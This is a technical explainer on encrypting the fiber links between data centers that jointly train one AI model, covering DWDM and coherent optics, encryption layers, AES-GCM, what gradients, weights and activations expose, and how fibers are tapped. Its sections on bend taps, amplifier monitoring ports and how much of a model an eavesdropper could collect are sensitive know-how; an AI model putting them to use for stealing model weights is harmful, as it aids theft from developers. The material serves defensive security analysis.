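# Encrypting the fiber links between data centers that train one AI model

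## How data centers are linked by fiber, and where encryption can be placed

Link encryption between data centers means encrypting everything that leaves one building on an optical fiber and decrypting it where the fiber enters the next. Cloud companies, banks and telephone carriers use it for ordinary traffic. It has become relevant to AI because the largest training runs no longer fit in one building. A training run spreads its work over many accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which have to exchange results continually. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) treats it as inevitable that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings. In the talk *Optics In and Around the Data Center* (2026), Gareau, an engineer at the optical equipment maker Ciena, gives power constraints as the reason for linking separate sites as well.

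In multi-site training, a single training run uses accelerators in two or more data centers. The industry calls the network that connects them "scale-across". According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network between its AI data centers, some of it newly built and some acquired years earlier and repurposed. Traffic that once stayed inside one guarded site now crosses countryside and city streets, where an outsider might tap it. The risk depends partly on where along the route the data are readable, which in turn depends on the equipment they pass through.

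### The path of a bit

When a GPU at site A sends a number to a GPU at site B, each bit of it starts as a voltage on a chip. A network card packs the bit with thousands of others into an Ethernet frame, a block of data with an address in front, and sends the frame to a switch. The cluster in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* has three tiers of switches: one switch joins the GPUs in a rack, the next joins the racks in a zone, and aggregation switches join the zones. The bit is electrical inside each switch, but between switches it may travel over copper or as light, since short optical links are common inside data centers. It can therefore change between electrical and optical form several times before it leaves the building.

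In that cluster, the aggregation switches of neighboring buildings connect directly to one another. Longer distances call for another layer. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer of large routers above the ordinary switches, for a cluster that will draw a gigawatt, with 16 to 48 petabits per second of capacity between each pair of regions. These are the training network's border routers, and they need large memories because of the distance. When a receiver runs short of memory, it sends a pause message (priority flow control, or PFC). The message takes about half a millisecond to travel through 100 km of fiber, and the sender keeps transmitting until it arrives. The receiver therefore needs room for about a millisecond of data, half of it already in the fiber when the message was sent and half transmitted while the message traveled. At 400 Gb/s, that is about 50 megabytes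 per link.

The bit travels from the router over one last, very short electrical connection to an optical module, or over a short cable to a separate box called a transponder. Either one turns the bit into light of a precisely chosen wavelength. A multiplexer merges that light with dozens of other wavelengths onto one fiber, an amplifier strengthens the combined light, and the fiber leaves the building. On a long route, the fiber passes through huts, usually unstaffed, that hold more amplifiers. At site B, the same steps happen in reverse.

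| Equipment | Form of the signal | Handles individual bits? | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, network card, cluster switches | Electrical, with short optical links between boxes | Yes | Site A |
| Border router | Electrical | Yes | Site A |
| Optical module or transponder | Electrical in, light out | Yes | Site A |
| Multiplexer, first amplifier | Light | No | Site A |
| Fiber and amplifier huts | Light | No | Outside the guarded sites |
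| Last amplifier, demultiplexer | Light | No | Site B |
| Module or transponder, router, switches, GPU | Light in, then electrical | Yes | Site B |

Shorter links need less of this equipment. In describing its backbone network, Meta lists three solutions by distance: plain optics up to about 3 km, stronger plain optics up to about 10 km, and multiplexed, amplified links beyond that. Its first long AI links are short enough not to need amplifier huts, which are necessary past about 150 km. Meta calls this fortunate because huts for so many fibers would be large and slow to build.

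### Many wavelengths, and several bits per flash

Dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM) sends many data channels over one fiber by giving each channel its own narrow band of infrared light. Filters at the far end separate the bands. One channel plan in OIF's *Implementation Agreement (IA) 400ZR* (2024), an industry specification for 400 Gb/s links, has 64 channels spaced 75 GHz apart, for a total of 25.6 terabits per second on one fiber. Meta uses a wider range of wavelengths to fit 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, or 51.2 terabits per second, on each pair of fibers (one fiber for each direction).

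The simplest way to send data over fiber is to vary the brightness of the light, which works well over short distances. Above 100 Gb/s, as ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) explains, long-distance systems instead use coherent transmission, which encodes data in the amplitude, phase and polarization of the light wave. The receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser to recover the phase, which a detector that measures only brightness would lose. In 400ZR, each symbol uses one of 16 combinations of amplitude and phase, so it encodes four bits. The two polarizations carry separate symbols, so the link sends eight bits at once, about 60 billion times a second.

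These links depend on a chip called the optical digital signal processor (DSP). On the sending side, it packs the Ethernet stream into frames, adds error correction and computes the waveform for the modulator. The fiber spreads the light pulses and rotates their polarization. On the receiving side, the DSP measures this distortion using known symbols that the sender inserted at regular intervals, then reverses it.

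The receiver still gets some bits wrong. Forward error correction (FEC) adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct these errors without asking for the data again. The 400ZR scheme nests two codes. The outer code turns every 239 bits into 255 and the inner code turns every 119 into 128, which together add about 14.8% to the data. With both codes, the link can tolerate a raw error rate of one bit in 80 and deliver about one wrong bit in 10<sup>15</sup>. At 400 Gb/s of data, this reduces errors from five billion a second to about one every forty minutes.

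A public document specifies both the codes and the "scrambler" that the 400ZR chip applies to the stream. The scrambler's name is misleading, because anyone with a suitable receiver can undo the scrambling. It combines the data with a fixed bit pattern that restarts from a published value at a published place in the frame.

### Amplifiers and regenerators

Light weakens as it travels through fiber, and one of the two ways to deal with this is an amplifier, which strengthens all the wavelengths together without converting the signal into bits. ITU-T notes that the power monitors on such routes likewise measure the light wave and not the information on it. An amplifier strengthens noise along with the signal and adds some noise of its own, so after enough amplifiers the receiver can no longer distinguish the symbols.

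A regenerator receives the light, recovers the bits electrically, corrects the errors and transmits a clean copy. According to ITU-T, most practical networks consist of all-optical stretches joined by converters of this type. If the traffic isn't encrypted, a regenerator site holds the plain data in electronic form, perhaps hundreds of kilometers from either data center. An intruder at an amplifier hut would have access to the light, but would have to bring a coherent receiver to recover the data. If the two ends encrypt the traffic, the amplifiers need no keys or changes. A regenerator needs no keys either, provided that it can find the frame boundaries and correct errors without decrypting anything.

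### From transponders to modules in the router

A transponder is a box between the router and the multiplexer that turns the router's signal into a DWDM wavelength. For years, the normal arrangement was to use transponders and keep routers and optical equipment in separate racks. The alternative is a coherent transceiver module small enough to plug directly into a router port.

The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), a body of more than 150 companies, wrote the 400ZR specification, which made such modules interchangeable between makers. OIF said in its announcement that operators of large data centers and their suppliers had asked for it. The first version, dated 10 March 2020, covers amplified DWDM links of up to 120 km and shorter single-wavelength links without amplifiers. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024) followed on 8 October 2024. It doubles the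 rate to 800 Gb/s over a single span, a stretch of fiber with no amplifier partway. In September 2026, OIF released 1600ZR, which carries 1.6 terabits per second on one wavelength over the same distance (Semiconductor Today, *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA, doubling capacity per wavelength*, 2026).

With faster modules, an operator needs fewer modules and router ports, but each fiber does not necessarily carry more data. The 800ZR channel plan has 32 channels spaced 150 GHz apart, which together carry 25.6 terabits per second, the same as 64 channels of 400ZR.

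Modules that depart from the ZR specifications transmit over longer distances. Juniper Networks' *Coherent Standards and Interoperability* gives a range of 450 km to more than 1,000 km for OpenZR+, a related format with stronger error correction. It also describes routers that transmit directly into other manufacturers' amplifiers and wavelength switches, with no transponder in between.

Much of the appeal of ZR modules is that they use less power. Meta's older transponders each drew up to 2 kW to carry 4.8 to 6.4 terabits per second. A ZR module adds 10 to 15 W to the router's power draw, so carrying 6.4 terabits per second over sixteen 400 Gb/s modules adds at most 240 W. Meta puts the overall power saving at 80 to 90%, and it can now terminate four fiber pairs in a rack that used to hold one.

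Transponders are still in use. Gareau describes regional networks as a mix of the two, and lists dedicated transponders among the equipment for training across sites. Ciena sells both, so it has no obvious interest in favoring either. Transponders get more data through each fiber and usually reach further, but they use more power and often send a proprietary signal that only the same maker's equipment can receive. An operator that is short of fiber may therefore choose differently from one that is short of electricity. The choice also affects encryption, because it determines which devices and chips are available to do it.

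### Layers, and where encryption fits

Network engineers divide the work of a network into layers, each of which handles a different unit of data. Layer 1, the physical layer, carries a steady stream of bits in fixed-size frames, which continue even when there is no data to send. Layer 1 equipment can carry the contents without detecting where one message ends and the next begins. Layer 2 handles Ethernet frames, whose addresses identify the devices at the two ends of a single link. Layer 3 handles internet (IP) packets, whose addresses identify the original sender and the final destination. A router removes the Ethernet header of each arriving frame, reads the IP address inside and writes a new Ethernet header for the next link.

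An IP packet travels inside an Ethernet frame, which travels inside the layer 1 stream. Encryption at a given layer covers the contents of that layer's unit but leaves readable whatever the equipment needs to forward it. The main reason to encrypt at a lower layer is that it hides more from someone who taps the link. They can still count packets and read the outer addresses under layer 3 encryption, while layer 1 encryption can reduce the whole channel to a constant flow of meaningless bits.

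On the path from site A to site B, encryption can go in any of these places:

- IPsec, the standard method at layer 3, encrypts IP packets in a server or a router, well before they reach the optical equipment.
- MACsec, at layer 2, encrypts each Ethernet frame as it leaves the border router and decrypts it in the router at the other end; Meta uses it between its aggregation routers.
- Encryption of the optical transport frame, at layer 1, happens after the equipment has packed the Ethernet stream into its long-distance frame and before it adds error correction.
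- A transponder or pluggable module can contain the encryption circuit itself, sometimes in its maker's own format, though the data path that 400ZR specifies has no such step.

The last two methods overlap, because the chip that builds the transport frame usually sits in the transponder or module. When that chip does the encrypting, the data are still readable on the connection from the router. That connection is a few centimeters of circuit board for a plug-in module, but may be a cable across the room for a transponder. Either way, it is inside the guarded building, and every method on the list encrypts the data before the light reaches the outside wall.

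### How AES-GCM works

The usual cipher in all these places is AES-GCM. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, uses a secret key to turn a block of 128 bits into another 128 bits that look random to anyone without the key. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a procedure for applying AES to longer data. Dworkin (2007) specified it for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*.

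The sender and receiver share a key. The sender also needs a number called the initialization vector, which need not be secret but which the sender must never use twice under the same key. The sender appends a counter to this vector, producing a series of blocks that differ only in their last digits, and encrypts each block with AES. The encrypted blocks, joined in order, form a keystream. The sender combines the keystream with the data by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

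For an example with four bits instead of 128, suppose the data are 1011 and the keystream is 0110. Their exclusive-or, 1101, travels down the fiber. The receiver has the same key and initialization vector, so it produces the same keystream and combines it with 1101 to recover 1011. AES generates the keystream without using the data. Dworkin notes that a device that can predict the next initialization vector can therefore prepare keystream in advance, and that the work is easy to split into parallel streams. Both properties suit a chip that must process hundreds of gigabits a second.

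Counter-mode encryption on its own hides data but doesn't protect it from changes. Suppose the message 1011 is encrypted as 1101. If an attacker flips the first bit in transit, the receiver gets 0101 and decrypts it to 0011, which is the original message with its first bit flipped. The receiver can't tell that anything has changed. An ordinary checksum, such as the one in the 400ZR frame, doesn't prevent this, because its formula is public and an attacker who alters the data can compute a new checksum to match.

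GCM adds an authentication tag for this purpose. The sender derives a second secret, H, from the key, uses it to combine the encrypted data into a single block, and hides the result with a mask made from the initialization vector. GCM uses a special arithmetic on 128-bit blocks, but small whole numbers show the idea. Suppose the encrypted data is 3 and 5, H is 4, the mask is 2, and the tag is the remainder after division by 11. The sender computes 3×4² + 5×4 + 2 = 70, so the tag is 4. If an attacker changes the 5 to a 6, the receiver computes 74, gets a tag of 8, and rejects the data because the tags don't match. To get the change through, the attacker would have had to raise the tag by H without knowing H. The tag can also cover data that the sender leaves unencrypted, such as an address that equipment along the way must read.

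The initialization vector must not repeat. Suppose, with the same toy numbers, that the sender reuses it and encrypts a second message, 0010, with the same keystream, 0110, to get 0100. An eavesdropper who takes the exclusive-or of the two encrypted messages, 1101 and 0100, gets 1001. This is also the exclusive-or of the two original messages, because the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper can guess one message, perhaps because it is a standard header, they can work out the other. Reuse also compromises the tags. If the sender sends 3 and 5, and then 3 and 6, under the same mask, the tags are 4 and 8, and subtracting one from the other gives H, which an attacker can use to forge messages.

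Dworkin warns that repeating an initialization vector with the same key may destroy GCM's security almost entirely, and advises against using GCM where uniqueness cannot be ensured. One construction in the standard splits the vector into a part that identifies the device and a part that counts, so that two devices with the same key cannot produce the same vector. A device still has to change its key before the counter runs out, and a fast link uses up counter values quickly. NIST is now revising the standard, and its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) proposes a wider variant that works on 256-bit blocks.

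Because of the tag, the optical equipment also has to encrypt data before adding error correction, and the receiver has to correct errors before checking the tag. A single wrong bit in the encrypted data makes the check fail, and the receiver cannot distinguish an attack from amplifier noise. At a raw error rate of one bit in 80, practically no frame would pass without this correction.

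## What a training run sends between sites, and what a recording would reveal

Companies would rather not split a training run across sites, because every link adds delay and one more thing that can fail. Epoch AI predicts in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that developers will build single campuses as large as they can, and will spread runs across sites only when they have no other option.

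Electricity is the main obstacle to training on a single campus. Epoch AI cites projections of 10 GW training clusters by the end of the decade, but the most spare capacity it found at any American gas power plant was about 800 MW. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request to connect a load of 200 MW or more. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* gives the power and space limits of a single facility as the reason for the company's network between sites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the computers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site draw 369 MW, and projects 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028.

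*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a multi-site run and xAI's Grok 3 as a single-site run. A developer with enough power at one site can still avoid the long links.

### The Meta and Microsoft networks

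"Scale-across" covers links of very different lengths. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* applies the term to any link over 500 meters, which includes some links within a single campus. According to Li and colleagues, Meta's buildings in the same region are tens of kilometers to 100 km apart, and its regions can be more than 200 km apart.

Bandwidth gets scarcer with distance. Engineers express this as oversubscription, the ratio of the traffic that machines on one side of a link could send to the traffic the link can carry. The ratio is about 3:1 to 8:1 between buildings in a Meta region, and 8:1 or higher between regions. A training job therefore has to keep most of its traffic local. In Meta's 100,000-GPU deployment, 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

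That fraction still needs an enormous link. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) thought it reasonable to expect 1 petabit per second between regions in the near future. Meta now gives a figure of 16 to 48 petabits per second.

Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are much further apart, roughly 700 miles according to GeekWire. Patel and colleagues say amplifiers are placed every 60 to 100 km, so even a straight route would have between 11 and 18 amplifier huts. Microsoft's announcements of the Atlanta site don't give the route's capacity. The closest figure comes from a 2025 keynote that Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, gave before the site was announced. The reference page *multicluster training* quotes him as saying that the network supports "up to 400 terabits", but it isn't clear whether he meant one route or the whole network.

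An eavesdropper has to receive individual wavelengths, so the table converts these capacities into wavelength counts. It assumes that each figure describes traffic in one direction, that every wavelength runs at its full rate, and that a fiber pair has 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, as in Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW training network. If Meta's figure combines both directions, its counts halve.

| Network capacity | Wavelengths at 400 Gb/s | Wavelengths at 800 Gb/s | Fiber pairs at 64 × 800 Gb/s |
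|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, low end (16 Pb/s) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 313 |
| Meta, high end (48 Pb/s) | 120,000 | 60,000 | 938 |
| Microsoft, 2025 figure (400 Tb/s) | 1,000 | 500 | 8 |

### Gradients and parameter shards

A model consists largely of its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At each training step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. They then calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the error. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Anyone who has the finished weights and knows the model's design can run the model, so the weights are the most valuable thing an eavesdropper could take.

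Li and colleagues list five ways to divide this work among GPUs. Three of them (tensor, context and expert parallelism) exchange so much data that Meta confines them to one zone of a building. That leaves data parallelism and pipeline parallelism for the long links.

In the simplest form of data parallelism, each site has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients so every copy receives the same update. Google trained its first Gemini models this way, with one copy in each group of 4,096 chips. In the scheme Epoch AI analyzes, each link carries about one model's worth of gradients in each direction at every step.

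An observer of this traffic would see only the changes to the weights. If a weight starts at 0.50 and three updates move it by −0.02, +0.01 and −0.03, the observer can work out that it has fallen by 0.04, but not that it is now 0.46. To recover the weights, they would need the starting values, the optimizer's settings and every gradient since the run began.

The starting values of a new model are random numbers, which each site can generate for itself from a shared seed. Keeping them secret protects the model less than it seems to, though. If a company continues training a published model, the starting values are already public. AdamW, which *DiLoCo* (2023) describes as the most widely used optimizer for transformer language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the starting values matter less as the run goes on. The main protection is that an observer must record nearly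 all of the traffic.

Gradients also contain some information about the training text. A language model has a table with a row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. If the model uses this table only for its input, a row's gradient is zero unless its token appeared in the batch, so the nonzero rows identify the tokens in the batch. For a batch of a few documents, that could reveal a lot about the text. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, trained on batches of up to 63 million tokens. Almost every common token appears in a batch of that size.

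Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) makes the exposure worse. Large models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so in FSDP each GPU stores only a slice, or shard, of the weights. Before computing a layer, it collects the missing shards from the other GPUs, and it discards them afterwards. Meta's training runs across buildings use FSDP on the links between buildings, so the current weights cross those links at every step, along with the gradients. If each of two buildings stores half the model, at least half the model must travel in each direction, and a complete recording of both directions for a single step would contain the entire model. Meta encrypts the links between its regions, so an observer there would also have to defeat the encryption.

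A variant called hybrid sharding (HSDP) keeps a full set of shards in each building and sends only gradients between buildings. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with 17 billion parameters. HSDP was slightly slower at moderate oversubscription, partly because it needs more memory, but 6.83% faster at 16:1. They studied speed and did not discuss secrecy, but their result matters for both, because a longer and more congested link gives operators a stronger commercial reason to stop sending weights over it.

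### Activations

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The first site might have the early layers and the second site the later ones. The first site sends the output of its last layer over the link, as a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The second site sends back the gradients with respect to those activations, and neither site sends its weights.

This traffic reveals more about the training data than gradients do, because the activations represent specific passages token by token. Before the first layer, a given token always produces the same list of numbers, so an observer there would have little more than a substitution cipher to break. Each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. Activations from deeper layers are harder to interpret without the weights, but they still depend on the exact text.

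A recording could also help someone imitate part of the model. In the pipeline schedules that Meta uses, a batch can enter the second site, pass through a block of layers and return to the first. An observer who recorded both crossings would have the block's inputs and matching outputs, and could in principle train a copy to produce the same outputs. The block's weights would change during the recording, so the examples would not be quite consistent with one another.

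An operator's choice of method depends heavily on the kind of model. For the 17-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token, Li and colleagues found data parallelism 28.47% faster than pipeline parallelism at 16:1 oversubscription. They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token. With 128 blocks, pipeline parallelism was 49.4% faster, because the volume of weights and gradients grows with the number of blocks and the volume of activations does not. An operator training a large mixture-of-experts model over distant sites may therefore send activations for reasons unrelated to security.

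### Periodic updates

With other methods, sites exchange nothing at most steps. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The sites average these differences, called outer gradients, and use the average to update a shared version of the model. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) synchronizes one part of the model at a time, each about every hundred steps, and reduces each difference to four bits. Tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters found no loss of quality from this compression.

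As with ordinary gradients, an observer sees only changes and would need the starting weights to reconstruct the model. Each change now combines a hundred steps of training, so it contains even less about any particular text. However, a complete recording is far easier to store, because it shrinks by the same factor as the operator's traffic. For a model with a trillion parameters, sending four bits per parameter every hundred steps takes 0.5 TB, while sending 2-byte gradients at every step takes 200 TB over the same hundred steps. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the totals in one direction are 500 TB and 200,000 TB.

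A newer version from Google DeepMind can expose the weights again. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program, the syncer, that collects pieces of the model's actual weights from each group of accelerators and returns updated pieces. The model is split into 24 pieces, and one piece goes each way at every step, so sending the whole model takes 24 steps. Whether the weights travel between sites depends on where the syncer runs. If the syncer's part for each group runs at the same site as that group, the weights stay local and only outer gradients need to travel between sites. If the whole syncer runs at one site, every other site has to send its weights there. A group that rejoins after a long failure also copies the up-to-date state from another group, which may be at a different site.

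### Checkpoints, training data and practice answers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, which lets a run resume after a failure. If the operator sends it to another site, as a backup or to start more GPUs there, an observer who records that one transfer gets the weights. The checkpoint also includes the optimizer's running averages. By Douillard and colleagues' count, these and the weights together take 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a trillion parameters.

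Training text is small by comparison. Epoch AI puts the training set of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at over 30 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 120 TB, which one 400 Gb/s channel could carry in 40 minutes. An operator can copy the text to each site before the run starts, so it may be on the link only briefly. An observer who recorded the transfer would have all of the text but would learn nothing about the weights from it.

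Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, adds another kind of traffic. The model generates large numbers of practice answers, and the optimizer reinforces the good ones. Epoch AI notes that this work is easier to spread across sites than the initial training. But a site that generates answers needs an up-to-date copy of the model. If the optimizer runs elsewhere, the weights have to cross the link repeatedly, and the answers have to travel back.

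The table gives the volume of data sent over a link between two sites for a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. The figure for activations is based on an assumed 16,384 numbers per token.

| What crosses the link | Approximate volume | Weights | Changes to the weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 2 TB each way per step | Only with a near-complete record and the settings | Yes | Little, if batches are large |
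| Parameter shards and gradients (FSDP) | At least 1 TB of each, each way, per step | Yes | Yes | Little, if batches are large |
| Activations (pipeline) | 33 KB per token per crossing | No, but possible imitation of some layers | No | Yes, in encoded form |
| Outer gradients (DiLoCo) | 0.5 TB each way per 100 steps | Only with a near-complete record and the settings | Yes | Very little |
| Weights to and from a remote syncer | 2 TB each way per 24 steps | Yes | Yes | Very little |
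| Checkpoint | 12 TB per copy | Yes | By comparing two copies | Very little |
| Training text | 4 bytes per token | No | No | Yes |

### Recording a single channel

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. A 400 Gb/s channel can carry them in 40 seconds. If an operator sends all the weights over one unencrypted wavelength, an eavesdropper with one suitable receiver can copy the model in that time.

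On a large network, however, the operator would divide the transfer among many channels. At Meta's 16 petabits per second, the same 2 TB could cross in a thousandth of a second, spread over 40,000 wavelengths. Each wavelength would carry only 50 MB of the model. To collect more, an eavesdropper on one wavelength would have to wait for later exchanges and hope that it carried different parts of the model.

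An eavesdropper who waits needs a lot of storage, because a busy 400 Gb/s channel delivers 50 GB every second, or about 4.3 petabytes a day. They could discard values once newer ones arrived, but only after working out which part of the model each packet belonged to.

### Recording a few channels out of many

Suppose that the operator sends a full set of weights at every exchange and spreads them at random over *N* channels, of which the eavesdropper records *k*. A given weight has a chance of *k/N* of landing on a recorded channel, and a chance of 1 − *k/N* of escaping. It escapes *s* exchanges in a row with probability (1 − *k/N*)<sup>*s*</sup>. The expected share of the weights that the eavesdropper has seen at least once is therefore

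1 − (1 − *k/N*)<sup>*s*</sup>

With 1,000 channels, which is what Microsoft's 400 terabits would need at 400 Gb/s each, the share grows as follows.

| Exchanges recorded | 1 channel | 10 channels | 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 48% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is the most important, because a single fiber can carry 64 channels. Someone who taps one fiber gets the light from all 64, though they would need a receiver for each. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW run, a step takes about five seconds, so a hundred exchanges would take a little over eight minutes. Meta's network gives more protection because it has 40,000 channels. An eavesdropper on one of them would see 2.5% of the weights after 1,000 exchanges, and an eavesdropper on 64 would see 80%.

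Even a full set of weights collected this way would mix values from different steps. After a long recording, the latest copy of each weight would be about 1,000 steps old on average if the eavesdropper recorded one channel in 1,000, and about 15 steps old if they recorded 64 channels. It is uncertain how well this mixture would work as a model. It might be useless early in training, when the weights change quickly, but could be close to the real model late in training. Streaming DiLoCo is some indirect evidence that the mixture could work, since its sites also synchronize different parts of the model at different steps and the result still trains well. However, its sites keep training and can adapt to the mismatch, while an eavesdropper would need enough GPUs to do some further training on the copy.

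The formula doesn't apply to gradients. An eavesdropper needs to record a weight only once, because each transmission contains its full current value. A gradient is only one of many updates that add up to that value. An eavesdropper who sees one channel in 1,000 will, on average, see one update in 1,000 for each weight, no matter how long they record. Spreading the traffic across channels at random therefore protects gradients much better than it protects weights.

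What an eavesdropper captures also depends on whether the traffic is spread randomly across channels. Networks commonly use ECMP, which assigns each connection to a path by a fixed calculation on its addresses. The same pair of GPUs then tends to use the same path at every step, so an eavesdropper on one channel keeps seeing the same part of the model. Their share of the weights stays near *k/N* as long as the connections and routes do not change, but they get an unbroken record of that part, which they would need to add up its gradients. The alternative, packet spraying, sends successive packets over different paths and comes much closer to the random case.

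In simulations by Li and colleagues, packet spraying was faster than ECMP at a link delay of 50 microseconds, which is typical of neighboring buildings. At 1,000 microseconds, it was up to 11.44% slower when each pair of GPUs had four connections or fewer, because network cards can track only a limited number of packets in transit. The random model therefore fits links between nearby buildings better than long routes between regions, unless operators find a way around that limit.

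Low-bandwidth training methods remove the protection that comes from having too much traffic to record easily. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s, about 1% of the capacity of a single 400 Gb/s wavelength. An eavesdropper on the right wavelength could record everything on such a connection, and at 5 Gb/s would need only 54 TB of storage a day. The low rate also makes the traffic easier to protect, since ordinary servers can encrypt it before it reaches any optical equipment.

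## How fiber is tapped, and how far tapping can be detected

Tapping a fiber means copying the signal between two sites while the link keeps working. To record training traffic this way, an eavesdropper first has to get some of the light out of the fiber. Cutting the cable is sabotage, which encryption doesn't prevent, and the operator notices at once because the traffic stops.

Intruders and governments can also get the data without touching the fiber. An intruder who takes over a border router can read whatever the router handles before encryption. A government can order a company to hand over data. If the order goes to a carrier that leases fiber to a data center operator, the carrier can supply only encrypted data, provided that the operator encrypts at both ends and keeps the keys. Link encryption gives no protection if the order goes to the operator itself.

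### How light gets out

An optical fiber carries light along a glass core, and a cladding of slightly different glass keeps the light in. At a sharp bend, some of the light escapes through the side of the fiber. The rest continues to the receiver, so the link keeps working with a weaker signal.

The other common way to tap a fiber is with a splitter, which divides light between two fibers in a fixed ratio. Installing one in a working fiber temporarily interrupts the link. But many routes already contain splitters, because amplifiers and multiplexers commonly have a monitoring port that diverts a small part of the light to the operator's test instruments. An intruder in an amplifier hut might therefore find a copy of the signal already available, and using it would add no loss. *Physical encryption and decryption for secure data transmission in optical networks* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024)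 identifies amplifier outputs as places where eavesdroppers can evade detection, because the light there is strong.

Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB is half the light, 1 dB is about 21%, and 0.2 dB is about 4.5%. A tap that diverts 1% of the light reduces the light reaching the receiver by only 0.04 dB.

### Measurements on two kinds of fiber

The type of fiber affects how much light a bend releases. Outdoor cables ordinarily use G.652, a single-mode fiber. G.657 is a bend-resistant fiber designed for buildings where cables have to turn tight corners. ITU, which standardizes both, notes that bend-resistant cable can also help in cramped parts of long-distance and data center networks, so a link between two data centers may contain either type.

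In *Eavesdropping G.652 vs. G.657 fibres*, Karlsson, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared the two fiber types at Chalmers University of Technology and the Swedish defense procurement agency. They bent each fiber in a 3D-printed rig, at two radii and through angles from 10 to 60 degrees, and measured the loss with a power meter. G.657 had to be bent further to lose the same amount of light. At 1550 nm, which is in the DWDM range, and at the tighter radius, G.652 lost 1 dB when bent through 20 degrees, and G.657 lost that much at 35 degrees.

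From this they concluded that G.657 is easier to tap, the opposite of what one might expect. They argued that light from a sharper bend is easier to focus on a detector, so an eavesdropper could catch more of it for the same loss at the receiver. But they didn't measure how much light a detector would catch from the bends in their rig.

They did give that figure for a commercial clip-on device, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The last column of the table below is the share of light that leaves the fiber multiplied by the share of that light the device catches.

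| Fiber | Wavelength | Loss at the receiver | Light leaving the fiber | Share of that light caught | Share of all light caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.652 | 1310 nm | 2.2 dB | 40% | 0.13% | 1 part in 1,900 |
| G.652 | 1550 nm | 5.2 dB | 70% | 1.05% | 1 part in 140 |
| G.657 | 1310 nm | 0.3 dB | 7% | 0.0001% | 1 part in 15 million |
| G.657 | 1550 nm | 1.5 dB | 29% | 0.001% | 1 part in 340,000 |

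At 1550 nm, the device caught about 2,500 times less light from G.657 than from G.652. Prysmian's *BendBright and Cyber Security* likewise argues that bend-resistant fiber leaks too little light for tapping tools to reconstruct the signal. Prysmian makes the fiber and has a reason to argue this, but the Swedish figures support it for this device, though one built for G.657 might do much better. The study also concludes that G.657 is easier to tap, yet inconsistently recommends extra security where G.652 is in use.

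Karlsson and colleagues estimated what an eavesdropper could recover by modeling a 40 km link in the Swedish defense network that carried a single 10 Gb/s signal. They assumed the eavesdropper had an ordinary receiver and a modest amplifier. With the commercial device on G.652 fiber at 1310 nm, enough light would reach the receiver anywhere within 15 km of the transmitter. A more efficient device, catching 1.5% of the escaping light, would work up to 21 km from the transmitter while adding only 0.2 dB of loss to the link, or along the whole 40 km while adding 1 dB. These distances are based on calculations of received power, and the experiment didn't include decoding any traffic.

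Network operators have still taken the result seriously. Cheng, Wang and Li (2025), of China Mobile, cite it in *Follow-up Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Datacenter interconnection*, a set of slides for an IEEE standards group, as evidence that links between data centers are vulnerable. They argue that encrypting these links should be mandatory.

### Coherent signals on many wavelengths

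The result for a 10 Gb/s signal doesn't directly apply to the links used for training. An eavesdropper on these links needs a coherent receiver instead of a simple detector. A 400 Gb/s signal also has many more possible symbols than one that only turns the light on and off. The differences between symbols are smaller, so less noise is enough to hide them. A faint copy of the light needs a lot of amplification, which adds more noise. The Swedish study doesn't address how strong a tap on a 400 Gb/s channel would have to be.

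Transponders that use a proprietary signal format are harder to eavesdrop on than those that use the public 400ZR format, but this protection is weak because the maker sells matching receivers to other customers.

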